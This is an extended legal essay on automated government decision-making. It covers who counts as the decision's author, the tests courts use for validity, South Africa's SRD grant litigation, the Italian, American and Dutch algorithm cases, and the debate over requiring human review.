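If an authority automates a decision without the necessary permission, most scholars think it has still made one. The decision is unlawful, but it normally has effect until someone gets it set aside. If the law called for discretion, however, it may be void from the start. The decision counts as the act of the authority as an institution, so nobody has to find out what an employee was thinking.

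### The minister as author

English law has long attributed decisions to people who did not personally make them. Under the *Carltona* principle, named after a wartime case, a civil servant's decision counts as the minister's own. The judges reasoned that a minister has too many functions to perform them all personally, and that she remains answerable to Parliament for what her officials do.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) examines whether decisions can be delegated to software, and shows that courts focus on who makes the final decision. In one case, a college argued that the Home Office was in effect letting colleges decide who could enter the country, because a student visa depended on a college's confirmation of a place. The Supreme Court disagreed because, although the confirmation was strong evidence, officials still made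 the final decision and refused a significant number of applicants who had one.

An official who approves a computer's recommendations without reading them also makes the final decision, at least formally, so the decision is legally the minister's. A fully automated refusal is harder to attribute to her because no civil servant has acted on her behalf. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, has warned that the rules on delegating to people may not carry over to machines. An official's unread approval can therefore count as the minister's decision when an automated system's output might not, even if she chose every important setting herself.

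Butler finds a better model in a dispute about punts. The Conservators of the River Cam, the body that manages the river in Cambridge, had left it to their river manager to prosecute unlawful punt operators. The High Court held that they had to set the policy on prosecutions themselves but could let him apply it to individual cases. Similarly, a minister cannot read every file, but she could decide which data a system learns from and which mistakes are tolerable, and so make the most important choices herself. As Butler admits, policy is hard to separate from its execution; the cut-off for a fraud score, for example, could count as either.

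### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom has since replaced in its own law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This wording implies that a decision can be made without human thought. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or that rest on the person's explicit consent. *Owning Decisions* lists several possible reasons for the rule: to prevent errors and discrimination, to preserve human responsibility and to protect human dignity.

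It also seems to leave a loophole, because one organization can calculate a score and another can act on it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers know as *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

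The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court also reasoned that if only the refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning of "a risk of circumventing Article 22". The scoring company, and not just the lender, must now comply with the article, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

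The ruling matters for government because, as Nathan Genicot argues in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), its reasoning covers any score that one body produces and another uses. In a British case Butler describes, the Home Office withdrew thousands of student visas after an exam company used voice-recognition software to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97% of 58,000 results. If officials nearly always acted on a flag, the court's reasoning would mean that the company's software had already made the decision.

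Genicot also points out a drawback of the test. The same score counts as a decision if one bank follows it automatically, but not if another bank treats it as one factor among several. The scoring company may have to inform people before it knows how the bank will use the score. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a related criticism, that a court could at least establish whether a human took part, whereas strong influence is hard to prove.

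Statistics can help courts judge whether officials defer to a score. Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off is more revealing than measuring how often officials agree with the score. That rate can be high even when they don't defer to it, because careful officials will often agree with an accurate score. If an agency pays 90% of claimants who score 89 and 10% of those who score 91, although their circumstances hardly differ, the score is determining the outcomes.

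### A mind or a decisive influence

Who counts as the author of a decision depends on the approach, even when the facts are the same. Suppose a company scores benefit claims for a ministry, and the ministry's computer refuses every claim that scores above 90, with no official involved.

| Approach | Author of the refusal |
| --- | --- |
| Majority in *Pintarich* | Nobody, unless the court accepts the officials' earlier approval of the system as the mental process |
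| Justice Kerr | The ministry, if it normally works this way and the letter looks like a decision |
| Statute that attributes the output | The official or agency named in the statute |
| Section 35a | The ministry, lawfully only if a legal provision allows it and there is no discretion or margin of judgement |
| *Carltona* | The minister, if judges extend the principle to machines |
| *SCHUFA* | The company, for a score that decides the claim, as well as the ministry |

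Australia's Federal Court had to decide whether the Tax Office had used a statutory power, while the CJEU had to decide who owed OQ the protections of Article 22. Article 22 would not have won Mr Pintarich his waiver, because it protects people from automated decisions but does not bind an agency to a favourable one.

Still, the tests give agencies opposite incentives. If a court looks for human thought, an agency that takes its staff out of the process weakens the case that it made a decision. That helps the agency when it wants to withdraw a promise, but not when it wants to enforce a debt. If a court looks for decisive influence, taking staff out of the process gives the agency extra duties. The European test, which looks for decisive influence, therefore creates better incentives for public bodies to answer for their software.

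But it can also divide accountability between two organizations. SCHUFA may have to explain OQ's score, but only the lender can grant her the loan, and it cannot explain the score. If a ministry bought its scores in the same way, a claimant could know who had made the decision about her and still find no single office able to both justify and change it.

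## The tests that make an automated decision valid

If a court accepts that a computer's output counts as a decision, it can ask whether the decision is valid, meaning that it has effect and that no legal flaw would justify setting it aside. Judges mostly use the tests they have long applied to officials. The details vary between countries, but six tests recur, and failing one can be enough to undo a decision.

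| Test | What a court asks | Record that would satisfy it | How software typically fails it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | Did a law let this body make this decision, and make it by computer? | The statute or regulation, matched to the version of the program that ran that day | Programmers add a condition the law does not contain |
| Discretion | If the law left a choice, did anyone make it in this case? | An officer's note of what she weighed, and examples of officers departing from the usual result | A cut-off meant as guidance hardens into a rule because the program offers no alternative |
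| Facts and evidence | Did the decision rest on relevant facts, with evidence for them? | The data, with its source and date, and tests of how often it is wrong | Old records or a crude proxy replace the person's actual circumstances |
| Fair hearing | Could she learn the case against her and answer it? | The notice, her reply, and a sign that somebody considered it | The form has no room for an explanation, or the method is secret |
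| Reasons | Do the stated reasons justify this result? | A letter that connects her facts to the legal rule | A stock phrase, or a score with no explanation |
| Equal treatment | Did like cases get like results, without an unjustified burden on one group? | Error rates for each group, before and after launch | The program works worse for some people, or some people cannot use it |

Authority comes first because a fair hearing is of little use before a body that had no power to decide.

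### South Africa's online grant

One pending case involves nearly all of these tests. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to help working-age adults through the pandemic, and has kept extending it since. About 8 million people receive R370 a month (roughly $23), less than half the official 2023 food poverty line of R760. To qualify, a person must have no more than R624 a month to live on.

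People apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then runs two automated checks every month. One searches for the applicant's name in government databases, such as those of the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. In the other, SASSA asks her bank how much money has come into her account.

In April 2022 the government made online applications compulsory and cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes this to the digital process in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), but the lower income limit must explain part of the fall. The government raised the limit to R624 later that year to settle a lawsuit.

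The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants then challenged the remaining rules. Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He struck down the requirement to apply online, both automated checks, and a ban on new evidence in appeals. He also found the size of the grant and the income limit unconstitutional, because inflation had eroded both.

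The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. It had not given judgment three months later, as Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The government has meanwhile put off a permanent income support policy, which it may have to redraft if it loses.

### Authority to automate

Some legislatures have expressly allowed computers to make decisions, as Britain has for benefits and Canada has for immigration. These provisions address the rule that an official may not delegate a power without permission. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (Administrative Law Matters, 2023), the legal scholar Paul Daly doubts that these provisions achieve much, because the decision must still pass every other test of validity.

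France set stricter conditions when a 2018 statute let authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect, upheld the statute and held that the authority must keep control of the program and be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. An algorithm therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's supervision and approval, or if the authority has to keep its working principles secret. The statute also makes a wholly automated decision void if it lacks a notice to the recipient that an algorithm produced it.

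The French rule directly addresses Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning after their makers have tested them. An agency that froze its fraud model and approved each new version would probably meet the condition on self-revision. It would still have to explain why the model gave an honest claimant a score of 94, which may be the harder condition to meet if the model is a neural network.

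South Africa's automated checks had a clear basis in the regulations, which named both databases and banks. The dispute was over whether the minister could lawfully make those regulations. Judge Twala agreed with the government that safeguards are necessary wherever public money pays for benefits. But he held that they must serve the purpose of the Social Assistance Act, which is to support people who cannot support themselves. The government may use safeguards to keep out fraudsters and people who do not qualify, but not to reduce the number of people who do.

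SASSA had also counted every deposit in an applicant's account as "income", which the judge thought the regulations did not support. Suppose a woman with no job receives R300 from a cousin towards a funeral and holds R400 for her neighbours' savings club. The bank check finds R700, which is over the limit, so the software correctly applies SASSA's rule and rejects her application. But the judge held that income and financial support mean only money that arrives regularly, so on his reading she has neither.

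The judge also found that the government used the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. There is less evidence that the government intended this than that the checks had this effect. The government had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients while estimating that 18.3 million people qualified, and it warned that a narrower definition of income could cost up to R60 billion more a year. It clearly knew that the exclusions saved money, but this does not prove that it designed the checks to do so. The appeal judges could reject the finding on motive and still hold that the checks defeat the aim of the Act.

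### Discretion that somebody exercised

Courts in England, and in many countries that inherited English law, let an authority adopt a policy for ordinary cases if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An authority that stops listening has unlawfully "fettered" its discretion. Australia's benefit cancellations showed that software makes this easy to do by accident, because officials cannot choose an option the program does not offer.

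Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), considered the problem twice in 2019. Both cases arose from the education ministry's use of an algorithm to carry out a plan to hire and place thousands of schoolteachers. In the first case, the algorithm sent teachers who had worked in upper secondary schools to lower secondary schools in distant provinces, to teach subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, lower-ranked teachers got the posts near home that the first group had wanted.

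The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019) encouraged automation for large, standardized procedures that involve no discretion. The judges treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people had written in mathematical form. They reasoned that because the computer has no discretion, the administration must exercise its own when it designs the program, and must provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, however unlikely.

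That December, the same section of the court was more permissive in the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). It found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to rule-bound decisions. The two positions are hard to reconcile. If officials make every choice in advance, nobody weighs circumstances the designers did not foresee, and the law usually grants discretion to deal with such circumstances.

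The December judges relied on human involvement to fill the gap. The office that holds the power must be able to check that the result is logical and lawful, and a person must be able to confirm or reject it. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, remains sceptical about machine learning in this area because he regards discretion as an expression of human reasonableness that automation cannot replace. *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi* (Sforna, 2023) explains that a regional court in Campania accepted algorithms in general in 2022 but also insisted on human control.

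Benelli (2025) reports in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* that in 2025 the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that merely supports a human decision. The distinction is sensible, but it gives agencies a reason to describe their software as support. A court can guard against this by asking how heavily the human decision relies on the software's output, as the EU's Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case.

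A program can be unlawful because it allows no exceptions, but also because its rules leave a gap that officials fill however they like. The regulations for South Africa's grant did not say what should happen if the bank check and the databases disagreed, and in practice the bank check prevailed. Judge Twala objected that this gave officials unlimited discretion over a constitutional right, although he made no separate order about it.

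### Facts and the evidence for them

Most disputes about rule-bound benefits are about facts. In the South African case, both sides accepted that the government's databases were unreliable. People stayed on the unemployment insurance or student aid lists after their payments had ended, and SASSA refused them without checking why their names were there. The government replied that applicants should keep their details up to date. The judge called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for the government's records.

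The applicants cited a 2021 report which found that some of the unemployment data was one to two years old, and estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that they put the error rate at 33% on appeal. Both rates are the applicants' figures, and the High Court did not adopt a figure of its own.

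The bank check used more recent information, and the Treasury defended it as the most reliable proof of income available. But a deposit doesn't show whether more money will follow, or whose money it is, since some applicants share an account with relatives.

The applicants had offered the judge a narrower remedy. SASSA would have had six months to report on how it would fix four named defects, such as double-counting payments between members of one household, and would have ignored bank results until the court was satisfied. The judge instead struck down the checks themselves. The narrower order would have fitted the evidence better, because a large deposit is a good reason to question an applicant before deciding, but not to refuse her without asking.

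Sometimes the formula is at fault rather than the data about one person. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some budgets had dropped sharply, and the state had at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs' experts eventually examined the formula and learned that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its records while building it, because so many contained errors.

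In 2016 a federal judge held that the tool Idaho used to set claimants' budgets was too unreliable to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A claimant could have found no errors in her file and still received a budget with no sound basis. An agency therefore needs both evidence about the person and evidence that its method works.

### A chance to answer

South Africa's rules on appeals made factual errors much harder to correct. An applicant could appeal online within 90 days but could not submit any evidence that SASSA did not have when she first applied. If a database wrongly listed her as employed, she could not send a letter from her former employer. The government's lawyers conceded in the High Court that this rule was too narrow, and the judge deleted the word "not" from the regulation so that appellants may submit new evidence.

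Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reported that counsel for the department and SASSA admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said that those people could appeal and have the information corrected. This is a good defence of an imperfect first check if the appeal can consider the correction. The applicants told the court that 99% of appeals fail. Appeals decided on the same faulty data would mostly fail even if many appellants were eligible, so this figure is not evidence that the original refusals were right.

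The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers partly by scores that a private company calculated from their pupils' test results, and it used low scores as a ground for dismissal. The company would not release its code, so teachers could not recalculate their scores or find errors. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, reasoning that a person cannot meaningfully contest a number that nobody outside the company can verify. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not check.

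The Houston judge wrote that if a secret method is incompatible with due process, the district should stop using it for such decisions, but he did not think the company had to give up its secrets. Dutch judges required disclosure in the same year. Farms and other businesses near nature reserves needed permits that relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected land. Opponents could see the program's results but not judge the choices behind them.

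The Dutch Council of State held that this put citizens at an unfair disadvantage against the government. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without being asked. Publication helps challengers more than a right to demand the code after losing, because they can find a doubtful assumption before the deadline to object. It also suits systems like AERIUS, whose assumptions affect thousands of permits at once.

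### Reasons that justify the result

In the leading Canadian case, *Vavilov* (2019), officials rather than software had cancelled the citizenship of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents later exposed as Russian spies. The Supreme Court held that a reasonable decision needs a coherent chain of reasoning that the facts and the law can support. Where the law requires reasons, the reasons the official gave must justify the result, even if a lawyer could later think of a good justification.

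A letter stating only that a claimant "scored 94" would fail the court's standard, and so would a fluent explanation written afterwards by someone who did not know how the score was produced. But a small error in an otherwise sound letter would not make the decision unreasonable.

Daly describes a case where the standard worked well. The Canadian government asked a tribunal to revoke two women's refugee status because their photographs matched those of Kenyan students. The women argued that officials had probably used facial recognition, which is known to misidentify Black women more often. The tribunal dismissed this objection without properly explaining why, and a judge quashed its decision mainly for that reason in *Barre v Canada* (2022). The judge did not need to establish how the software worked, or even whether officials had used it.

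EU law treats explanation as a right of the person whose data a system uses. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

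A breach of this right does not by itself invalidate a public decision, but the information may reveal a flaw that does. If she is told that one more year at the same address would have earned her an acceptable score, she can ask whether the law allows the authority to consider her address.

Italian law makes the link to validity more directly. The Consiglio di Stato required algorithms to be "knowable", which covers who wrote them, how, with what priorities and with which data. An explanation must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. The education ministry had refused to give teachers the source code, arguing that it was not an administrative document and was protected by intellectual property law. In the December judgment, the Consiglio di Stato replied that a company that supplies tools for exercising public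 power accepts the transparency this requires.

Iorio points out that most teachers would not have understood the reasoning even with full access to the code. He borrows an American distinction between "fishbowl" transparency, which lets people see what an agency does, and "reasoned" transparency, which gives them its reasons. A specialist may need fishbowl transparency to find an error like Idaho's, but a refused applicant nearly always needs the agency's reasons.

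Even good reasons for a decision can leave out the software's influence on it. Canada's immigration department sorts some visa applications by computer and approves the simple ones automatically. Officers then see only the more complicated files, and Daly suspects that this could make them stricter without their noticing. A court reviews a decision on the material the officer had, which would not show that the officer had become stricter.

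### Equal treatment

The December judgment of the Consiglio di Stato also established an Italian principle of non-discrimination in algorithms, which requires an authority to correct poor data or a badly chosen statistical method that leads to discrimination. Such faults can cause discrimination even when the authority explains its program fully and an official supervises it. The teachers in the earlier case had a simpler complaint, that colleagues with lower rankings and less experience had received better posts.

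An overall error rate can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a check of applicants' bank accounts gives the wrong result for 2% of people who have their own account and 12% of those who share one. If a tenth of applicants share an account, the overall error rate is only 3%, even though those applicants are six times as likely to get a wrong result. An agency that publishes only the overall rate may not know about this difference.

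In South Africa, applicants were treated unequally before any check ran. People applying for other grants can go to a SASSA office, where staff help them, but applicants for this grant must use the internet. The government argued that the process was quick and that people in rural areas could borrow a phone from a friend or their chief. Judge Twala found no reasonable justification for treating the poorest applicants this way and added the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the regulation.

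The appeal judges pressed the same point. One asked why SASSA offices could not help people who were too poor "to even buy a cellphone", Damons reported. Counsel cited self-service kiosks, help by email and community visits, and warned that using staff to process a system with 15 million people on it would cause "administrative paralysis". That warning gives some reason to oppose the order striking down the automated checks, but much less reason to oppose applications in person, because a clerk could enter an applicant's answers into the same computer system without deciding the claim.

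Some courts would examine the difference less closely. The Houston teachers lost their equal protection claim because, for most government classifications, American judges ask only whether there is a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a crude tool can pass that test.

### When the flaw made no difference

Courts in many legal systems refuse to overturn a decision for an error that could not have affected it. In England and Wales, judges must normally refuse a remedy if the result would highly likely have been substantially the same without the unlawful conduct, though they may grant one for reasons of exceptional public interest. In Australia, an error usually has to be "material", meaning that the decision could realistically have been different without it. In Italy, courts cannot annul a rule-bound decision for a procedural defect if the decision's content plainly could not have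 been different.

This approach has advantages. If a claimant earns three times the limit, another hearing would not help her, even if a computer failed to send her a notice. Overturning the refusal would delay other people's cases and give her false hope. The rule can also spare a citizen from having to go back to the same officials. In *Vavilov*, the judges did not send the case back because the law allowed only one answer, and Mr Vavilov remained a Canadian.

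However, judges are often too confident about what would have happened if the agency had followed the procedure. Sir Robert Megarry, an English judge, warned in 1969 that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". When a person never had a hearing, nobody has seen their evidence. If an agency could always rescue a decision by showing that the result was right, it would have little reason to follow the procedure.

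Whether a flaw is material depends largely on whether the law leaves any discretion. If the law fixes the outcome, a court can recalculate it from reliable facts and see whether the flaw changed it. If the law leaves discretion, the court usually cannot know what an official would have chosen, so a failure to exercise that discretion will nearly always be material. For example, it would be very hard to prove that all 964 Australian job seekers would still have lost their benefit if someone had considered their circumstances.

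Proof that the result was right must also come from outside the disputed method. Robodebt's income averaging gave the correct figure for people whose wages never varied, but the department could not tell from the calculation who those people were. A decision based on averaging was therefore invalid even when the person owed the money. She could have the debt set aside and then receive a lawful demand for the same sum once the department had seen her payslips.

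A flaw is harder to excuse when nobody can explain the software. The Consiglio di Stato held that being unable to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts was enough in itself to invalidate the procedure. Taken literally, this would undo even a correct assignment. But the judges also found that the actual assignments were irrational and seemed to conflict with the statute, which required the ministry to follow the teachers' preferences. They therefore did not have to decide whether correct assignments made by an opaque program would stand. Under the Italian rule on harmless defects, the ministry might save such an assignment by redoing it by hand from the rankings and preferences.

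### The other 1%

South Africa's Constitutional Court has said that the state need not meet "an impossible standard of perfection" in carrying out social rights. In August, counsel for the Treasury similarly told the appeal judges that "some compromises have to be made" in a system of this size. An agency with a 99% accurate program could add that its human officials made more mistakes, and it would be strange if the law required a government to keep the less accurate method.

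Yet a 1% error rate across 15 million people means 150,000 wrong results. The Social Assistance Act gives the grant to each person who meets the conditions, so an applicant who meets them has a right to it even if the system refused her. The system's accuracy in other people's cases does not outweigh her own evidence, such as a bank statement.

A computer that is 99% accurate overall may also be wrong much more often when it refuses people. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 95,000 of them are eligible, and the computer makes 1,000 mistakes, all of them wrongful refusals. It refuses 6,000 people, the 5,000 who do not qualify and 1,000 who do, so one refusal in six is wrong. A court considering refusals needs that error rate, but an agency can quote its overall accuracy without calculating it.

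Both arguments are sound because they answer different questions. A government may lawfully use a program that it knows will make some mistakes, if the program is a reasonable way to apply the law. Each wrongful refusal is still open to challenge, and the agency cannot defend it by citing the program's average accuracy. Whether the arrangement as a whole is lawful depends heavily on what happens to the people affected by its mistakes. SASSA's bar on new evidence would have been hard to defend even if its checks had been 99% accurate, because an eligible person could have proof of her eligibility and still lose.

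What an agency knows about its program's errors also matters. If the errors are random, the agency can reasonably rely on appeals to correct them. But if it learns that the program regularly refuses people who share a bank account, it knows in advance whom it is likely to treat unlawfully, and it can ask them about the account before refusing them. Judge Twala found it "incomprehensible" that officials went on using databases they knew to be inaccurate. His criticism would apply even if the error rate were much lower than the applicants in that case alleged.

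## When a human answer is needed and when it only adds delay

Missouri has experienced something close to the "administrative paralysis" that South Africa's government feared if staff had to process grant applications. Applicants for food aid there under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) must complete an interview with a caseworker, usually by phoning a call centre. In late 2023 the average wait on the interview line was over an hour, according to KCUR (2024), the Kansas City public radio station. The state automatically refused anyone who had not completed an interview within 30 days, including people who had tried and failed to get through, and these refusals made up about half of the total.

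*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) explains how abandoned calls lengthen such queues. A family that needs food cannot go elsewhere, as a shop's customer could, so it calls again. Some applicants called ten or twenty times. In 2024 a federal judge held the state's administration of the programme unlawful, because refusals depended on whether people could get an interview rather than on whether they qualified. The average wait was still nearly 50 minutes in March 2025, according to *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program* by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, whose lawyers represent the applicants. The state has appealed, according to the centre's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction*.

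These families lost food aid because the rules required a conversation that the state did not have the staff to hold, not because a computer misjudged them.

### Three demands

People who want "a human in the loop" may mean any of three things. The first is that an official decides every case. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) defends this for decisions whose harm nobody can adequately repair. It argues that accountability then requires a person to take part in making the decision, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the results is not enough.

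Others ask only that people can reach a human after the computer has decided. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge such decisions.

Another option is to make some person or office answer for the whole system, including its rules, thresholds and error rate. Caputo (2026) gives a good reason in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. If one of several thousand officials has an odd bias, overturning one of her decisions does little for anyone else and may not even change how she decides the next case, but when a court orders an agency to improve an algorithm, the correction applies to every case the algorithm handles.

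The costs of these demands grow at different rates. An agency that doubles its caseload needs about twice as many officials to decide every case and more staff to handle complaints, but it still needs only one office to answer for the rule. But that office must be able to change the software. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in Britain. One described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they wanted improvements.

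### Reasons for wanting a human

Whoever writes a rule cannot foresee everyone it will apply to. An official can notice that a job seeker missed an appointment because her child was in hospital, even if the form has no box for it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that this often matters. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that a speed limit of 50 miles an hour leaves no room for judgment, unlike an instruction to drive reasonably, and many benefit rules resemble the speed limit. If the law makes no exception for hospital visits, the official can't make one either. Huq is right about decisions bound by fixed rules, so unusual cases justify a human decision-maker mainly where the law leaves discretion or sets a vague standard. Fixing a rule that keeps producing harsh results requires someone with the power to change it.

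A human may also catch mistakes. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person investigated and found the error. By contrast, Michigan's unemployment agency let its MiDAS system make findings of fraud without any human involvement from October 2013 to August 2015, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). If a claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud, impose a penalty of up to four times the benefits she had received, and start taking money from her wages and tax refunds. In 2024 the state settled a class action covering about 3,000 claimants for $20 million.

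But an official told to treat silence as fraud would have reached the same findings. A reviewer helps only if she is allowed to question the rule or the data that caused the error. She can also change correct results. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding a risk-scoring tool.

Another argument is that an official can give reasons for her own decision. But Caputo observes that a refused claimant often gets a form letter that cites obscure criteria and does not tell her what evidence she lacked. He thinks language models could write individual explanations much more cheaply, if agencies ensured they gave the actual grounds. Officials' letters can also hide the real grounds, and courts cannot directly observe an official's thinking. The case for a human is stronger when the claimant has a follow-up question. If the letter says she can do sedentary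 work, she can ask which jobs, and an official who cannot name any may have to change the decision. A chatbot could also reply, but its reply is worth little unless an office agrees to stand by it.

People may want a human to hear them even if it does not change the result. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers chose between imaginary hiring systems. Giving a human the final decision made people 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants. A right of appeal added 16 points, and this effect was no larger when the system made more mistakes, which suggests that people did not want appeals only to correct errors. However, the experiment concerned private employers and did not tell people how well the appeals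 worked.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports similar evidence from a British experiment on government decisions about tax, welfare and bail. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but left people feeling less in control. Trust and the feeling of control both fell sharply when the description stressed that decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge.

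Huq answers that a human decision can be more humiliating than a machine's. A hurried official may air a claimant's failings, dislike her or look down on her, while a machine does not judge her in that way. He also suspects that the wish for a human is partly habit, and that the next generation may not share it. Preferences do change, but an agency has to deal with the people applying now. The better objection is that human contact does not guarantee respect, as when callers spend an hour on hold to Missouri's call centre.

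A human step can also act as a deterrent. An official who has to defend a decision has a reason to take care, and her limited time restricts how often the state can use its power. Huq accepts that human involvement slows the state down, but whether that is good depends on what is being slowed. A shortage of staff would have held back the debts issued under Robodebt, but in Missouri it held back food aid. Deterrence is therefore a better argument for requiring a human before the state takes something away than before it gives something. It is also a weak argument if a minister chose the rule and a caseworker only signs the decision, because the caseworker's fear does not make the minister more careful.

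Someone has to decide how many honest claimants an agency may wrongly refuse in order to stop one fraud. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* describes acceptable error rates as value judgements, and in a democracy the people who make them should answer to voters. This is a reason for people to set the error rate, but not for them to decide each claim. Voters can control one published rule more easily than thousands of caseworkers who each apply their own standard. Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible automation might serve democratic accountability better than current practice does.

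Democratic control includes the freedom to choose the less accurate method. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city went back to human judgement under pressure from residents, and that the hit rate fell.

### Huq's case against a general right

Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to a general right to a human decision. Huq interprets such a right as a demand for human judgement after a machine has classified someone, since people design every system and so are always involved earlier. He tests four grounds for it: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and wider effects such as the concentration of power. He concludes that none justifies a general right.

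His main worry is what he calls "undue process", an extra safeguard that leaves people worse off overall. His example is criminal sentencing. American federal judges once had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities.

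He also doubts that the right people would appeal. Besides the Catherine Taylors, whom the computer wrongly refused, there will be applicants it rightly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors. They can appeal too, and may do so more often if they have more money or education, and a human reviewer cannot always tell the two groups apart. Each mistaken reversal can do harm, for example by using up a benefit that could have gone to someone in need.

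Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports this proposal and predicts that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. Huq excludes decisions that have an ethical component or too little data, and he acknowledges that many systems governments now use are badly flawed.

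His argument is strong against a rule that a human must check every output, but weaker against a right to reach someone afterwards. He maintains that what matters in Catherine Taylor's case is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it got her case wrong. That may be enough for a bail prediction, where nobody yet knows the right answer. But a person who meets the legal conditions for a benefit, such as South Africa's grant, has a right to it. His proposal also needs somebody to answer for the system as a whole, because a claimant who goes to court over a badly calibrated machine has to sue whoever runs it.

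### Officials can be inconsistent too

Asylum decisions in the United States show how much results can vary when a human decides every case. In San Francisco, individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in six years of data up to August 2025 from TRAC, a research group that compiles immigration court records. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the cases, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adjusted for such differences in 2008 and still found large gaps between judges. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative were at least four times as likely to succeed before the most generous judge as before the strictest.

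The process also takes years, with millions of cases waiting before some 600 judges, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. And results can change with the choice of judges. In the two years to September 2026, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned, and in June 2026 the courts refused 94% of asylum cases. TRAC (2026) lists the change of judges as one factor in the rising refusals. A government that changes outcomes by replacing officials is harder to hold to account than one that has to publish a new rule.

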